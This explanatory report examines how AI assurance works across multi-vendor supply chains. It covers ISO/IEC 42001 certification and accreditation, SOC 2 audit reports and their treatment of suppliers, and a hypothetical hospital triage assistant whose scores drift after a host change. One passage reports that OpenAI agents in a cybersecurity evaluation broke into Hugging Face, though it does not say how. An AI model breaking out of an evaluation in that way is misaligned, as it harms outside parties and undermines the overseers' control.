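# Interoperable assurance for AI systems: audits, evaluations and incident reports across many vendors

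## What it means to check an AI system built by many companies

AI assurance means giving people outside a company good reason to believe a claim about an AI system, for instance that it ranks patients safely. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Going pro?* (2025), a British study of the people who do this work, defines it as practices that "measure, evaluate and communicate the trustworthiness of AI systems". These practices include audits, impact assessments and red teaming (deliberate attempts to make a system misbehave).

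A typical AI product combines one company's model with another company's computers and a third company's software, and a fourth organisation uses the product. Much assurance practice assumes that one organisation answers for the whole system, which is now true of few AI products. Each organisation may hold its own certificates and test results. Assurance is interoperable when one party can read, compare and rely on another's results without redoing the work.

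### The companies in the chain

The chain starts with companies that design and make chips, such as Nvidia and TSMC. Cloud companies such as Amazon Web Services, Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud fill data centres with those chips and rent out the computing power. Model developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral train models on computing power they rent or own, often with data from specialist suppliers. A host, which may be the developer or a separate cloud company, then runs the finished model and sells access to it. Application providers build products on models they did not train, and deployers use those products in their work. Banks, schools and hospitals are usually deployers.

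One company can hold several of these roles at once, and companies are sometimes connected in unexpected ways. For example, *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026) records that ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, has accessed OpenAI's models through a licence from Microsoft Azure.

In their November 2026 study, they tried to map the whole network from public documents. Starting with 36 large model providers, they searched Google for news of each provider's partnerships, investments, licences and other deals in each month since November 2022. They ran every page through a language model twice to extract pairs of linked organisations and the type and direction of each link. This produced more than 13,000 documents and about 9,700 organisations. Merging variant names and dropping organisations that appeared in fewer than three records left 4,520 organisations and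 37,472 links.

Among companies with established ties, the best-connected tenth hold about 80 per cent of the ties. Concentration is highest in computing hardware, where 740 companies appear but, on a standard index, the ties are as concentrated as if about 18 companies held equal shares. For models, 1,204 companies appear, and the concentration is equivalent to about 28 companies with equal shares.

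These numbers count reported relationships, so they are not market shares. About four-fifths of the links rest on a single document. The extraction looks sound. In a hand check of 50 records, 45 matched their sources in every field, four had sources that could not be checked, and one had the wrong status. Coverage is the bigger weakness because private contracts leave no public trace and the search began from the large model companies. A hospital's purchase from a small software firm, for example, will rarely show up.

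Concentration could help assurance, because one good report from a large host could serve thousands of customers. It could also hurt assurance, because a large host has little reason to write a report for any particular customer. Cobbe, Veale and Singh (2023), in *Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains*, point out that such providers depend only slightly on each customer, while the customer may depend on the provider for its whole product.

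### Five kinds of check

People in the field use several words for checking, and the words are easy to mix up.

| Kind of check | What it examines | Who does it | What document results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audit | An organisation or system, against stated criteria | An internal or outside auditor | A written finding |
| Evaluation | How a model or system behaves under test | The developer, a customer or an outside laboratory | A measured result, such as an error rate |
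| Certification | Whether an organisation or product meets a standard | An independent certification body | A certificate |
| Accreditation | Whether a certification body is competent and impartial | An accreditation body | A formal confirmation of the certifier's competence |
| Incident report | An event that caused harm or could have | Usually the company that noticed it | An account for a regulator, a customer or the public |

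Certification and accreditation cause the most confusion. ISO and IEC, two international standards bodies, publish ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for how an organisation manages its AI. As the think tank CEPA explains, ISO does not audit organisations or issue certificates. Private certification bodies do this work, and in January 2026 the UK's national accreditation service, UKAS, accredited one of them, the British Standards Institution.

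An evaluation measures what a model does with a given patient, which a certificate for good management does not. But the evaluation doesn't show whether anyone would notice if the model changed a week later. A careful buyer wants the certificate, the evaluation and information about past incidents.

*We Already Have a Framework for AI Assurance*, a post by the auditing firm BABL AI, distinguishes the practitioner who gives the assurance from the "intended users" who rely on the report. In a long supply chain, those users may be several contracts away from the practitioner and unable to ask them questions.

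### A hospital's triage assistant

In a hypothetical case, a hospital's emergency department buys a triage assistant from a software firm. The assistant reads the nurse's notes and the patient's vital signs and returns an urgency score between 0 and 1. Patients who score 0.70 or more go to the front of the queue. A separate developer trained the model that produces the score, and the software firm accesses that model through a cloud host, another company that charges for each request.

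One night the host starts storing the model's weights (the numbers learned in training) at lower precision to make the model cheaper to run. Urgency scores fall by about 0.04. A patient with chest pain and a confusing history, who would have scored 0.72 on Monday, scores 0.68 on Tuesday and waits two hours.

The hospital sees that patient get worse in the waiting room. It also sees the rankings and how often nurses overrule them, but it can't see the model or Monday night's change. It may not even know which host the software firm uses, though an AI bill of materials, a machine-readable list of the system's parts, could include that information.

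The software firm knows its own cut-off and its own test results. It can see the scores the host returns, and might notice the drift if it monitors them closely. It cannot see the weights or the host's machines, and it learns what happened to patients only if the hospital tells it.

The host knows exactly what it changed and when. But the triage assistant is only one of its many customer accounts, and the host's records don't show that a score of 0.68 sent someone to the back of a queue. The developer has the training data, the original weights and a list of the model's known weaknesses, but it may never have heard of the hospital.

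Companies steer language models with system prompts, which are standing instructions that the model receives along with the user's text. More than one company in a supply chain can add its own instructions. *Position is Power* (2025), a study of such prompts, notes that each organisation sees only its own additions, and ties this to the wider problem of visibility along supply chains.

Cobbe and colleagues call that problem the accountability horizon, the point in the chain beyond which a company cannot see. A company generally knows its direct contract partners and may know their partners, but it tends not to see further. For the hospital, the software firm is one step away, the host two and the developer three. Judging the risk requires knowing how the model was made and how people use it, and Cobbe and colleagues argue that in many chains nobody knows enough about both. In *Regulating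 autonomous and agentic AI*, Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026) reach much the same view from a study of four regulatory regimes. Both arguments rest on legal and technical analysis, and neither includes a count of how often the problem occurs.

### When every part passes

Suppose each company had tested its own part. The developer evaluated the model at full precision, and it did well. The host compared answers to general questions before and after its change and found almost no difference. The software firm checked its 0.70 cut-off against old patient records, and the urgent patients scored highest. All three results are accurate. The harm occurs because the host's change lowers scores slightly while the cut-off stays at 0.70, so everyone who used to score from 0.70 to just under 0.74 now falls below it.

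In *How Supply Chain Dependencies Complicate Bias Measurement and Accountability Attribution*, Sharma and Molamohammadi (2026) describe a résumé parser that shows no bias by itself but contributes to discrimination once an employer combines it with a particular ranking algorithm and filter. They expect the same conditions in healthcare. More generally, Cobbe and colleagues argue that statistical guarantees may not hold when systems are joined, and that the owners may have tested their components against different criteria. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) call it an "abstraction error" to judge a whole system from one part examined in isolation.

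Sharma and Molamohammadi go further and argue that no single party could see enough to audit the combined system, even with full cooperation. That claim seems too strong for their evidence, which is a literature review and a reading of three sets of rules. The difficulty is getting the host, the firm and the hospital to open their records to one auditor. If they all did, the auditor could run Monday's patient data through Tuesday's system and find the fault in an afternoon.

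Without that cooperation, it is hard to trace a harm back to its cause. A wrong ranking could come from the weights, the prompt, the cut-off or the host's machines, and it would look the same to the nurse in each case. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (Hopkins, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) makes the related point that, in AI supply chains generally, different inputs can lead to the same output, so the output alone does not identify its source.

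### Why owners keep components closed

Companies withhold information from auditors partly to protect trade secrets, because weights, training data and prompts are expensive to produce and easy to copy. They also worry about security, since a detailed account of a system's defences can help an attacker. The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) reports both concerns among firms under audit. It also reports that some firms put delivery to customers first, and some do not realise that their systems pose a risk. Firms that don't know what an auditor needs may also fear handing over too much.

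Privacy is also an obstacle, because the host's logs could contain patients' notes and the hospital cannot simply send its records up the chain for a developer to look for a fault. Liability is another. Cobbe and colleagues describe how providers use service agreements to disclaim responsibility for what happens through their services, and a provider that does this has little to gain from documents that link its own change to a patient's harm.

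Some of this secrecy is legitimate. Brundage and colleagues accept that many safety-relevant details should stay confidential, and observe that companies already show sensitive material to financial auditors, possible buyers and penetration testers (hired hackers who look for weaknesses) under strict terms. This precedent works well for a developer and its auditor, but it helps the hospital less, because the hospital is three steps removed from the developer and needs a result it can use without inside access.

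### Four tests of interoperable assurance

**Shared terms and criteria.** In the EU AI Act, "deployer" means the organisation that uses an AI system, which would be the hospital. Reed and colleagues use the word for the company that adapts a model for a particular purpose, which would be the software firm. A contract that obliges "the deployer" to monitor for errors could therefore apply to either the hospital or the software firm. The International Chamber of Commerce's policy paper *AI governance and standards* (2025) finds similar differences in how standards bodies define risk, transparency and robustness.

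The hospital needs test results in a comparable form, showing what each test covered, on which version of the model and under what conditions. At present it would struggle to compare one laboratory's figures with another's. According to *AI Standards for Global Impact*, from the UN's telecommunications agency, the ITU, laboratories' safety evaluation protocols are rarely interoperable, and annual certificates go out of date because models change weekly. Brundage and colleagues want audit findings to state their assumptions and to expire automatically when those assumptions fail. If the software firm's test result had carried the condition "valid at full precision", it would have expired on Monday night, though somebody would still have had to tell the firm.

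The hospital cannot send its own auditors into the host's data centre, so it has to accept a report that someone else commissioned. Partnership on AI (2024), a non-profit coalition, uses "institutional interoperability" for a close alignment between institutions' functions, which can let them recognise each other's work. The rules behind that work can still differ; ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) states that interoperability does not require identical rules everywhere. Recognition also carries a risk, because a flaw in one report affects every customer who relies on it. Auditors and other evaluators therefore need to be accredited or checked in some other way.

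The host has to warn the software firm before it changes how it runs the model, and the firm has to warn the hospital. The hospital has to report harm to the firm, and the firm has to report it to the host. The hospital has a contract only with the firm, so each contract in the chain must repeat these duties. Large buyers can insist on this when they purchase, and the ICC lists procurement requirements among the ordinary tools of technology governance. A small software firm has less bargaining power. Cobbe and colleagues note that cloud providers usually offer smaller customers a standard contract and reserve the right to change or withdraw a service at will. A firm on those terms may get advance warning of a change only if the law requires it, so it matters whom a law such as the EU AI Act counts as a provider or a deployer.

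## ISO/IEC 42001: certifying how a company manages AI

ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, is an international standard for AI management systems, which are the policies, roles, risk assessments and reviews an organisation uses to govern its AI. Its scope covers organisations of any size and type that provide or use products or services with AI in them (ISO/IEC, 2023). The developer, the host, the software firm and the hospital in the triage example could therefore all be certified under it.

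CEPA lists AWS, Google Cloud, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and IBM among the certified companies and calls the standard "AI's first global trust mark". The certificate covers only the management system. Nexurion's *ISO/IEC 42001:2023*, a vendor's guide, points out that a model or product cannot be certified.

### From scope to management review

A company starts by deciding what its management system will cover. Under one certifier's checklist, SIS Certifications' *Documentation required for ISO/IEC 42001:2023 certifications* (2024), applicants supply a document identifying their role, a list of the people and organisations with an interest in their AI, a scope that takes the role into account, and a commitment from top management. The triage software firm would describe itself as a provider that builds on someone else's model. It could put all its products in scope or only the triage assistant.

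The company then assesses how likely each risk is and how bad it would be. It also carries out an impact assessment, which covers consequences for individuals, groups and society. For the software firm, losing the hospital's contract is a risk to the business, while a patient with chest pain waiting two hours is an impact on a person. A separate standard, ISO/IEC 42005, gives guidance on impact assessments, including how to record a system's foreseeable uses and misuses and the people it may affect. Because it is guidance, companies don't get certified against it. AI Governance Handbook's *International Standards (ISO/IEC)* (2026) dates the standard to 2025.

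Next, the company chooses controls, which are measures to reduce those risks. Annex A of ISO/IEC 42001 lists 38 controls under nine objectives, covering data quality, testing, event logs and information for users, among other topics. The company checks its choices against this list for omissions and may add controls of its own. It then records which controls it has adopted or excluded, and why, in a statement of applicability. For example, a hospital that trains no models might exclude the controls on acquiring training data.

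Once the system is running, the company audits itself at planned intervals. Its top managers review the results, and staff correct any problems. The standard doesn't set a required level of performance for any of these steps. For example, a company must decide how it will test a triage model, but the standard sets no maximum error rate.

### The controls for suppliers and customers

The last group of controls in Annex A deals with other companies in the supply chain. Control A.10.2 requires an organisation to allocate responsibilities for the AI system among itself, its partners, its suppliers and its customers. A.10.3 requires a process for ensuring that what the organisation buys from suppliers fits its approach to responsible AI. A.10.4 requires it to take its customers' needs and expectations into account.

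Another group, A.8, concerns information and includes documentation for users, a way for outsiders to report harm, and a plan for telling users about incidents.

If the software firm adopted all of these, it would write down who watches for drift in the urgency scores, review the cloud host before signing, and give the hospital a manual and a number to call. These steps would help, but A.10.3 measures the supplier against the buyer's own approach and prescribes no contract terms. The firm could ask the host for 30 days' notice of any change to the model. If the host refused, the firm could record the risk, accept the host's standard terms and still pass its audit, provided its own policy allowed this.

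### How certification works

Certification bodies must follow ISO/IEC 17021-1, the general rules for certifying management systems. Since July 2025, ISO/IEC 42006 has added requirements for AI. India's accreditation body, NABCB, examines certification bodies using a checklist, the *Artificial Intelligence Management System (AIMS) Documentation Review Report*, which lists both sets of rules clause by clause.

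The first audit has two stages. In stage 1, the auditors read the company's documents, learn how the management system is meant to work and judge whether the company is ready for stage 2. They write a report, which the certification body reviews before going further. In stage 2, they check whether the company has implemented the system and follows its own policies. They interview staff, watch work in progress and sample records.

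Auditors record each failure to meet a requirement as a nonconformity. The company must fix major nonconformities, and the certifier must verify the fixes, before it can issue a certificate. For minor ones, the company only needs an acceptable plan to fix them. If the certifier can't verify a major fix within six months of the end of stage 2, it must repeat stage 2. People who took no part in the audit make the final decision on certification.

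A certificate normally lasts three years. The certifier does a surveillance audit each year, the first within 12 months of the certification decision. These audits look at complaints, changes and earlier nonconformities, but need not cover the whole management system. In the third year, the certifier does a fuller recertification audit before the certificate expires.

Between visits, the company must tell its certifier "without delay" about anything that may affect the management system's ability to meet the standard. The examples in ISO/IEC 17021-1 include a new owner, a change of scope and major changes to processes. A host that stores one model's weights at lower precision has probably not changed its management system, so it would have nothing to report. Any notice goes to the certifier, not to customers.

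Customers don't automatically see the audit report either. The certifier gives it to the company and must keep nearly everything else it learns confidential. Anyone may ask the certifier whether a certificate is still valid and what it covers.

### What ISO/IEC 42006 adds

ISO/IEC 42006 requires every auditor to have a university-level education or the equivalent, at least four years of full-time work in IT or data protection, and at least one year of experience with AI. Auditors also need 24 hours of relevant training and recent experience auditing management systems. The team as a whole must know the client's technology and line of business, so a team auditing the triage firm would need some knowledge of healthcare. The team must also be able to trace signs of a serious incident back to the part of the management system that failed.

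The person leading an audit team should have taken part in at least three ISO/IEC 42001 audits. Few people had done so in 2025, so for up to two years after the year of publication, the rules accept three audits under ISO/IEC 27001, the information security standard, instead. People whose main experience is in security may therefore lead some AI audits.

Certifiers compete for clients and can charge less for a shorter audit. ISO/IEC 42006 limits how short an audit can be by setting a method for calculating the minimum time. The certifier can divide the hours among its auditors but can't reduce the total, and it must add time when it needs to evaluate the correction of a nonconformity.

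The rules on conflicts of interest are strict. ISO/IEC 17021-1 bars certifiers from selling management-system consulting to their clients or carrying out their internal audits. ISO/IEC 42006 specifies that a certifier may not advise its ISO/IEC 42001 clients on management systems for AI, information security, data protection or risk management. The certifier also may not carry out an internal audit under the name "inspection" or outsource the certification audit, but it may teach public courses. The client still pays the certifier, so a financial tie remains.

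Separate consultancies can sell any amount of help. E Com Security Solutions, for example, advertises that all its ISO/IEC 42001 clients passed at the first attempt and that its support typically takes two weeks. The advertisement shows only what is on sale, but a company that builds its management system in two weeks will have few operating records for an auditor to sample.

Before the audit, the certifier must ask whether the client will withhold anything confidential, such as source code, raw data or records of how well its controls work. If the certifier decides it can't do an adequate audit without that material, the audit can't go ahead until the client grants access. This is a sensible way to deal with proprietary components in long supply chains, but the certificate doesn't have to list what the auditors didn't see.

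The certifier must also check that the client's risk assessment covers services outside the scope, such as cloud hosting. The software firm's auditor would therefore ask how the firm manages its dependence on the host, but would not audit the host.

### Accreditation and recognition abroad

Anyone can set up as a certifier, so buyers rely on accreditation bodies, which usually operate within one country, to check them. The American firm Schellman was the first certifier that the ANSI National Accreditation Board (ANAB) recognised for ISO/IEC 42001, in 2024, according to Gauthier and Leist in *IBM becomes first major open-source AI model developer to earn ISO 42001*.

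Accreditation bodies also evaluate one another. Under an arrangement set up by the International Accreditation Forum (IAF), bodies that have signed for a given type of certification agree to treat certificates issued under each other's accreditation as equivalent. A British hospital could then give an American supplier's certificate from an ANAB-accredited firm the same weight as one from a firm accredited by UKAS, the British body, and the supplier would not need a second audit.

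The arrangement gives some confidence that two certifiers worked to the same rules, but their clients may have chosen very different scopes. It also doesn't oblige a hospital or a regulator to accept the certificate. CEPA notes, for instance, that ISO/IEC 42001 is not interchangeable with the European quality-management standard written to support the EU AI Act.

The introduction to ISO/IEC 42006 (ISO/IEC, 2025) describes a second kind of reuse. A body that certifies AI products can take an existing management-system certificate into account "to avoid double tests". In principle, the body could then concentrate on testing the product.

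Checking a certificate is fairly easy when the certifier takes part in IAF CertSearch, an online database. According to Elevate Consult, a consultancy, a buyer can confirm there that the certificate is valid, that the certifier is accredited, and that the accreditation body belongs to the IAF. Google Cloud's *ISO/IEC 42001* page directs customers to this database for its certificate.

Nobody seems to have published the total number of ISO/IEC 42001 certificates. The latest figures from ISO's survey, in Global STD's *ISO Survey 2024* (2025), cover 16 standards but not this one. They show 96,709 certificates for information security and almost 1.5 million for quality management.

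There is no public total of accredited certifiers either, but there are at least four. ANAB has accredited Schellman and, according to DEKRA (2025), DEKRA's American certification company. UKAS has accredited the British Standards Institution. Microsoft reports that the International Accreditation Service accredited Mastermind, which certified Microsoft 365 Copilot.

Several of the best-known certificates are older than ISO/IEC 42006, which set AI-specific rules for auditors in July 2025. AWS announced its certificate in November 2024, and Anthropic received one in January 2025.

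### A close reading of one certificate

Snowflake is an American company whose cloud platform lets customers store data and run AI on it. Schellman's *Certificate of Registration* (2025) for Snowflake has two pages, and one long sentence contains most of what a buyer needs to know.

The certificate covers one legal entity, Snowflake Inc., and doesn't name any subsidiaries. Its scope is the management system "supporting the Snowflake AI Data Cloud Services", which identifies a family of services but doesn't list features or models. A customer who uses another company's model through Snowflake can't tell from the certificate how far Snowflake's controls apply to that model.

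Schellman certified Snowflake as an AI producer, an AI developer and a provider of AI products and services. ISO also defines the role of AI customer, which the certificate does not list. If Snowflake's recruiters used an outside firm's software to rank job applicants, the certificate would not appear to cover that use.

The only location listed on Snowflake's certificate is an office in Menlo Park, California, which Schellman describes as the main location of the management system. No data centres are listed. The certificate refers to a statement of applicability, version 2025.1 of 29 January 2025, but doesn't include it, so a buyer who wants to know which controls Snowflake excluded must ask for that document.

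Schellman finished its on-site work on 21 April 2025 and issued the certificate two days later. It is valid until 22 April 2028. According to the conditions at the foot of each page, the audit was not designed to detect or prevent crime or acts that may lead to a breach, and Schellman gives no warranty that the information is fit for any particular purpose. The conditions also bar Snowflake from using the certificate to label its products or services.

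Snowflake's certificate isn't unusually narrow, and other companies draw the boundary in other places:

- AWS announced a certificate for four named services: Amazon Bedrock, Amazon Q Business, Amazon Textract and Amazon Transcribe. A firm that used a different AWS service would have had to check whether AWS had added it.
- IBM's certificate applies to the management system for its Granite language models, so it concerns a family of models and not a cloud platform.
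- Oracle obtained certification for several separate AI management systems within one legal entity, Oracle America, Inc.
- ServiceNow, which sells business software, includes tools built on other companies' models as well as its own.
- MSECB's *SAP SE ISO 42001 Certificate* (2025) covers the AI that SAP uses itself along with the AI in its products.

SAP's certificate also shows why the version matters. MSECB first certified the company in September 2025, but the current certificate took effect in May 2026 and is based on a statement of applicability from March 2026. A customer with an older copy could be relying on a different set of controls. SAP publishes its statement, so customers can compare the controls.

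The scope of a certificate is sometimes hard to find. The Cloud Security Alliance's *STAR Registry Listing for Anthropic, PBC* (2025) records an ISO/IEC 42001 entry without stating what it covers. Anthropic lists the certificate in a help article about its commercial products and directs readers to its trust portal for the documents.

### Management and model behaviour

A management audit doesn't test how well the assistant ranks patients, so a company could follow an orderly approval process and still approve a bad model. CEPA acknowledges that a certificate doesn't guarantee that ChatGPT's answers are accurate or that Gemini is unbiased. Google Cloud, which is certified, notes that the standard "does not mandate specific AI controls".

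ISO/IEC 42006 requires auditors to check more than paperwork. They must determine whether the management system is effective, whether the company has identified the controls it needs, and whether it has met its objectives. But the company sets those objectives, so if the software firm aims to review its cut-off once a year and does so, the auditor has little reason to object, even though scores can drift overnight.

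Defenders of the standard can reply that management is the only thing all vendors have in common. A test of urgency scores makes sense for the software firm, but the host runs thousands of unrelated applications and the hospital has no model of its own to test. All of them can put someone in charge, assess risks, keep records and respond to complaints. Management requirements also still apply when the technology changes. Alexandru Voica of Synthesia, an AI video company, told CEPA that rigid laws struggle to keep pace with AI, and that standards had given his company structure for managing risk, security and privacy.

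This reply is partly right. Every organisation in the chain has a management system of some kind, and a shared standard for it gives an auditor a starting point. But there are other possible common layers. All four organisations could also agree to report incidents on the same form, or to warn their customers before a change. Either would have helped the hospital more on Tuesday morning than another certificate. The standard also fits every vendor partly because it leaves so many choices to each one, so two certified companies may have different controls, tests and levels of acceptable risk.

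Nobody seems to have compared incidents at certified and uncertified companies, which would be the best evidence. Most of the public evidence comes from the companies themselves. Gauthier and Leist, who work for IBM, report that the Granite audit took under three months and found no nonconformities. AWS reports no findings at its first surveillance audit, in November 2025. Such results could mean that the companies manage AI very well or that the audits were undemanding, and readers can't tell which from the announcements. Companies that do badly are also unlikely to announce it.

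OpenAI states on its *Security & privacy* page that its ISO/IEC 42001 management system covers the models and AI products it offers to consumers and businesses, and lists its roles as producer and provider. The page had the same wording in June 2026, the month before OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The independent evaluator METR later described the break-in.

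Whether the certificate had any value depends on its scope. OpenAI's description mentions products and models but doesn't make clear whether the management system covers internal evaluations of research models. The page doesn't name the certifier either. Other OpenAI pages don't clarify the scope. OpenAI's *Product compliance status* (2026), updated at the end of July, lists eight enterprise products against three audit programmes, none of which is ISO/IEC 42001.

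The break-in gives no support for treating the certificate as a sign that a company's AI is safe, whether or not evaluations were in scope. If they were, the break-in is evidence that a certified system can fail badly. If they were not, the certifier had no duty to examine some of the company's riskiest work.

The rules give a certifier ways to respond to a serious failure. It can visit at short notice after a complaint, and it must suspend a certificate when the management system has persistently or seriously failed to meet the requirements. A customer can ask whether a suspension is in force. The certifier's findings from a special visit generally stay confidential, so outsiders can't easily learn whether the management system worked as intended after an incident.

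### Four certificates for one triage assistant

Suppose all four organisations behind the triage assistant held valid certificates on the Monday night when the host lowered the precision of the model's weights. Each certificate would cover something different.

| Organisation | Likely scope | What its auditor would look for |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Training and releasing models | Tests before release and a record of known weaknesses |
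| Host | Running models for customers | A procedure for approving and testing changes |
| Software firm | Designing and supporting the triage assistant | A risk assessment that includes the host |
| Hospital | Using AI in patient care | Staff who monitor the assistant and act on harm |

All four organisations could pass an ISO/IEC 42001 audit. The developer and the host had each followed their own testing procedures. The software firm had listed "changes by the cloud provider" among its risks and planned a yearly review. The hospital had trained its nurses to overrule the assistant when a score looked wrong. No auditor was responsible for checking whether a cut-off of 0.70 still worked after a change in the host's data centre.

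The software firm can't fill that gap by citing the host's certificate. AWS tells customers in its guidance on the standard that they remain responsible for defining their scope, putting controls in place and demonstrating conformity. The same would apply to the hospital if it relied on the software firm's certificate.

The certificates would still help after the patient was harmed. Each organisation should have a named person responsible for the system, and the host should have a record of Monday's change, so an investigator would know whom to call and what to ask for.

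For some protection beforehand, the hospital would need to check more than the certificates. It could ask the software firm for its statement of applicability and check whether the firm had adopted the supplier controls. To learn what those controls mean in practice, it could then ask which host the firm uses, whether that service is in the host's own scope, and whether the host has promised to give notice before changing how the model runs. If the host has made no such promise, the firm could run a fixed set of old patient records through the assistant every morning and compare the scores with the previous day's. That would have caught the drop of 0.04 on Tuesday, before most of the day's patients arrived.

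## SOC 2, the AI Controls Matrix and AIUC-1: audit reports that build on other companies' reports

An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate shows who passed an audit and roughly what the audit covered. Customers who want to see the controls themselves, especially in the United States, usually ask for a SOC 2 (System and Organization Controls) report. It can run to a hundred pages and lists each control the auditor tested, how they tested it and the result. The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) writes the rules, and only licensed accounting firms can issue the reports.

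SOC 2 also has an established way of dealing with suppliers. A software firm's auditor can leave the firm's cloud host out of the audit, and the reader can consult the host's own report. In principle, a hospital could follow its supply chain by reading each supplier's report in turn.

### What goes into a SOC 2 report

The company's managers first write a description of the system, including its staff, software, data and machines, and what they have promised customers. They then choose which of five categories the audit will cover: security, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy. Security is compulsory, and companies add the others depending on their promises to customers. Fitzgerald (2026), in *The Proposed 2027 SOC 2 Trust Services Criteria*, a guide from the compliance-software company Secureframe, counts 61 criteria across the five categories, 33 of them for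 security.

Each criterion describes a result, such as keeping unauthorised people out of the system. The company designs its own controls to achieve that result, and the auditor judges whether they do.

In a Type I report, the auditor gives an opinion on the design of the controls on a single date. In a Type II report, the auditor also tests whether the controls worked over a period, often six or twelve months. Suppose the software firm requires two engineers to approve every change to the triage assistant. The auditor might pick 25 changes from the past year and look for both approvals. If one approval is missing, the auditor records an exception in the report. The overall opinion can still be "clean", meaning the auditor has no reservations serious enough to qualify it, so a careful customer also reads the list of exceptions.

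### Leaving suppliers out or bringing them in

When a company depends on a supplier's controls, its managers can report those controls in either of two ways. A table in a written statement on health-plan cybersecurity, published by the US Department of Labor (2022), shows both options.

Under the inclusive method, the system description covers the supplier's relevant controls, and the auditor tests them along with the company's own. The supplier's managers must sign a statement about their part of the system and give the auditor access. A small specialist or a sister company might agree to this, but a cloud host with thousands of customers could hardly do it for each customer's auditor.

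Under the carve-out method, the description explains what the supplier does but leaves out the supplier's controls. The company's managers must list the controls they assume the supplier has, which the AICPA calls complementary subservice organisation controls. The auditor doesn't test those controls, but does examine how the company monitors the supplier. For instance, the company might read the supplier's SOC 2 report every year.

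Under either method, the managers also list controls that customers must operate themselves (complementary user entity controls). A hospital might have to close the accounts of nurses who leave, because the software firm has no way of knowing who has left.

A criterion still applies when a supplier does all the relevant work, and the company must describe how it meets the criterion through the supplier, according to *Demystify SOC 2* (2023), a summary of the AICPA's updated guide by the accounting firm Moss Adams. The company should also disclose how it assesses and reduces the risks that suppliers create.

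The managers have some discretion over who counts as a supplier for this purpose. The duty to list assumed controls applies only when the company needs the supplier's controls to keep its own promises. The software firm might decide that its cloud host meets this test but the model developer, with whom it may have no contract, does not. The hospital could then read the whole report without learning who trained the model.

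The AICPA handles suppliers differently in another examination, which covers an organisation's whole programme for managing cybersecurity risk. According to the statement published by the Department of Labor, managers are responsible for every control in that programme, even if a third party performs it. A reader would have fewer gaps to look for, but the examination covers only cybersecurity.

### Three clean reports and one missing check

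Suppose the hospital obtains Type II reports from the software firm, the host and the developer, all with clean opinions.

The software firm's report covers the triage assistant but carves out the host. The firm's managers assume that the host guards its data centres, backs up data, and tests and approves changes to the model service. They expect the hospital to report any rankings that look wrong.

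The host's report covers its data centres and the service that runs models for customers. Its auditor sampled changes and found that staff had tested and approved each one. The precision change went through the same procedure. The host's managers expect customers to check that the output suits their own applications.

The developer's report covers its training systems and the storage of the original weights. The developer's managers leave running the model to the host.

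All three sets of assumptions are reasonable, but they don't fit together. The software firm relies on the host to test changes, while the host relies on the software firm to check how the changes affect urgency scores. The firm needs to hear about a change to know it should check. The host has promised notice only when it withdraws a model, so nobody compares Tuesday's scores with Monday's.

A diligent firm could find this gap before any patient was harmed. It would match each customer duty on the host's list to one of its own controls, and would see that it had none for "check the output". Someone has to do this matching by hand, because companies word their lists differently and don't share a numbering system.

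The host's latest report can also miss a change made after the audit period, such as a change of precision in November when the period ended on 30 September. Companies often cover the months since the last report with a "bridge letter", in which managers state that nothing important has changed. No auditor checks the letter, and the host's managers might sincerely consider the new precision unimportant.

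Of the SOC 2 categories, processing integrity is the closest match for a wrong urgency score, because it covers whether a system's processing is complete, accurate and timely. A firm that promises its customers only security can leave this category out. The hospital would then have a clean report that doesn't address whether the assistant ranks patients correctly.

Finally, the hospital may struggle to obtain the reports. SOC 2 reports are for customers and others who know the system well, and companies usually share them under a confidentiality agreement. The hospital isn't the host's customer, and the software firm's agreement with the host may forbid sharing the host's report.

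### Different tests behind the same opinion

The current SOC 2 criteria date from 2017 and none is specific to AI, but an auditor can still examine an AI system under them. Change management, for example, covers the authorisation, design, development, testing and approval of changes, according to the anonymous practitioner guide *SOC 2*. But each company decides what testing a change to a model requires.

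Suppose two firms sell triage assistants. Both have engineers review any change to their code, and the second also rescores a set of old patient records every morning. Both could meet the criterion and receive clean opinions, but only the second would have noticed the drop of 0.04.

Some auditors encourage clients to do more. Baker Tilly's *AI controls for SOC 2 reports* recommends keeping traceable records of model changes and continuously checking a model's accuracy, including for drift, to support processing integrity. This is good advice for the triage firm, but another accounting firm may not ask for the same things.

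The AICPA also publishes "points of focus", which are features of good controls that an auditor may consider under each criterion. They make audits somewhat more alike, but Baker Tilly notes that a company's controls don't have to address every point if they meet the criterion as a whole.

A hospital choosing between the two triage firms could find the difference by comparing the tests listed in their reports, which is an advantage over an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate. But someone at the hospital would need to know what a good test of a triage model looks like.

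### The AICPA's two proposals

In late October 2026, the AICPA proposed its first major rewrite of the SOC 2 criteria since 2017. Umesh (2026) reports in *AICPA seeks feedback on proposed SOC 2 criteria update* that the draft adds points of focus on AI governance, model monitoring, prompt manipulation, data poisoning, disclosure of AI-generated output, training data management and the risks of automated decisions. The public can comment until 15 January 2027. If the AICPA approves the criteria, they will apply to audits that start on or after 31 December 2027, though companies may adopt them earlier.

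The draft has 50 criteria, down from 61, and no separate criterion for AI. Fitzgerald cites an analysis that found language about AI in 17 of the 50. For example, auditors would consider unapproved AI tools when they look at access controls, and AI used in a system's inputs, processing and outputs when they look at processing integrity. Change management would grow from one criterion to three.

The draft would give suppliers their own criterion, CC8.1, with two new points of focus. One covers assessing suppliers such as cloud hosts, whether the report includes them or carves them out. The other covers third-party components, which the draft defines broadly enough to include AI models, software, plugins and APIs. Fitzgerald points out that many companies track only the suppliers they have contracts with, and a model API may never go through the purchasing department.

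This would improve the triage firm's audit. An auditor would have a clear reason to ask which model the assistant uses and how the firm evaluates it, even if the firm has never dealt with the developer. The point on monitoring models could also lead the auditor to ask about drift. But both are points of focus, so a firm could have no daily check on its scores and still get a clean opinion. According to the draft, guidance on applying the criteria to AI is still in development. Until it exists, two auditors could reasonably ask for quite different evidence.

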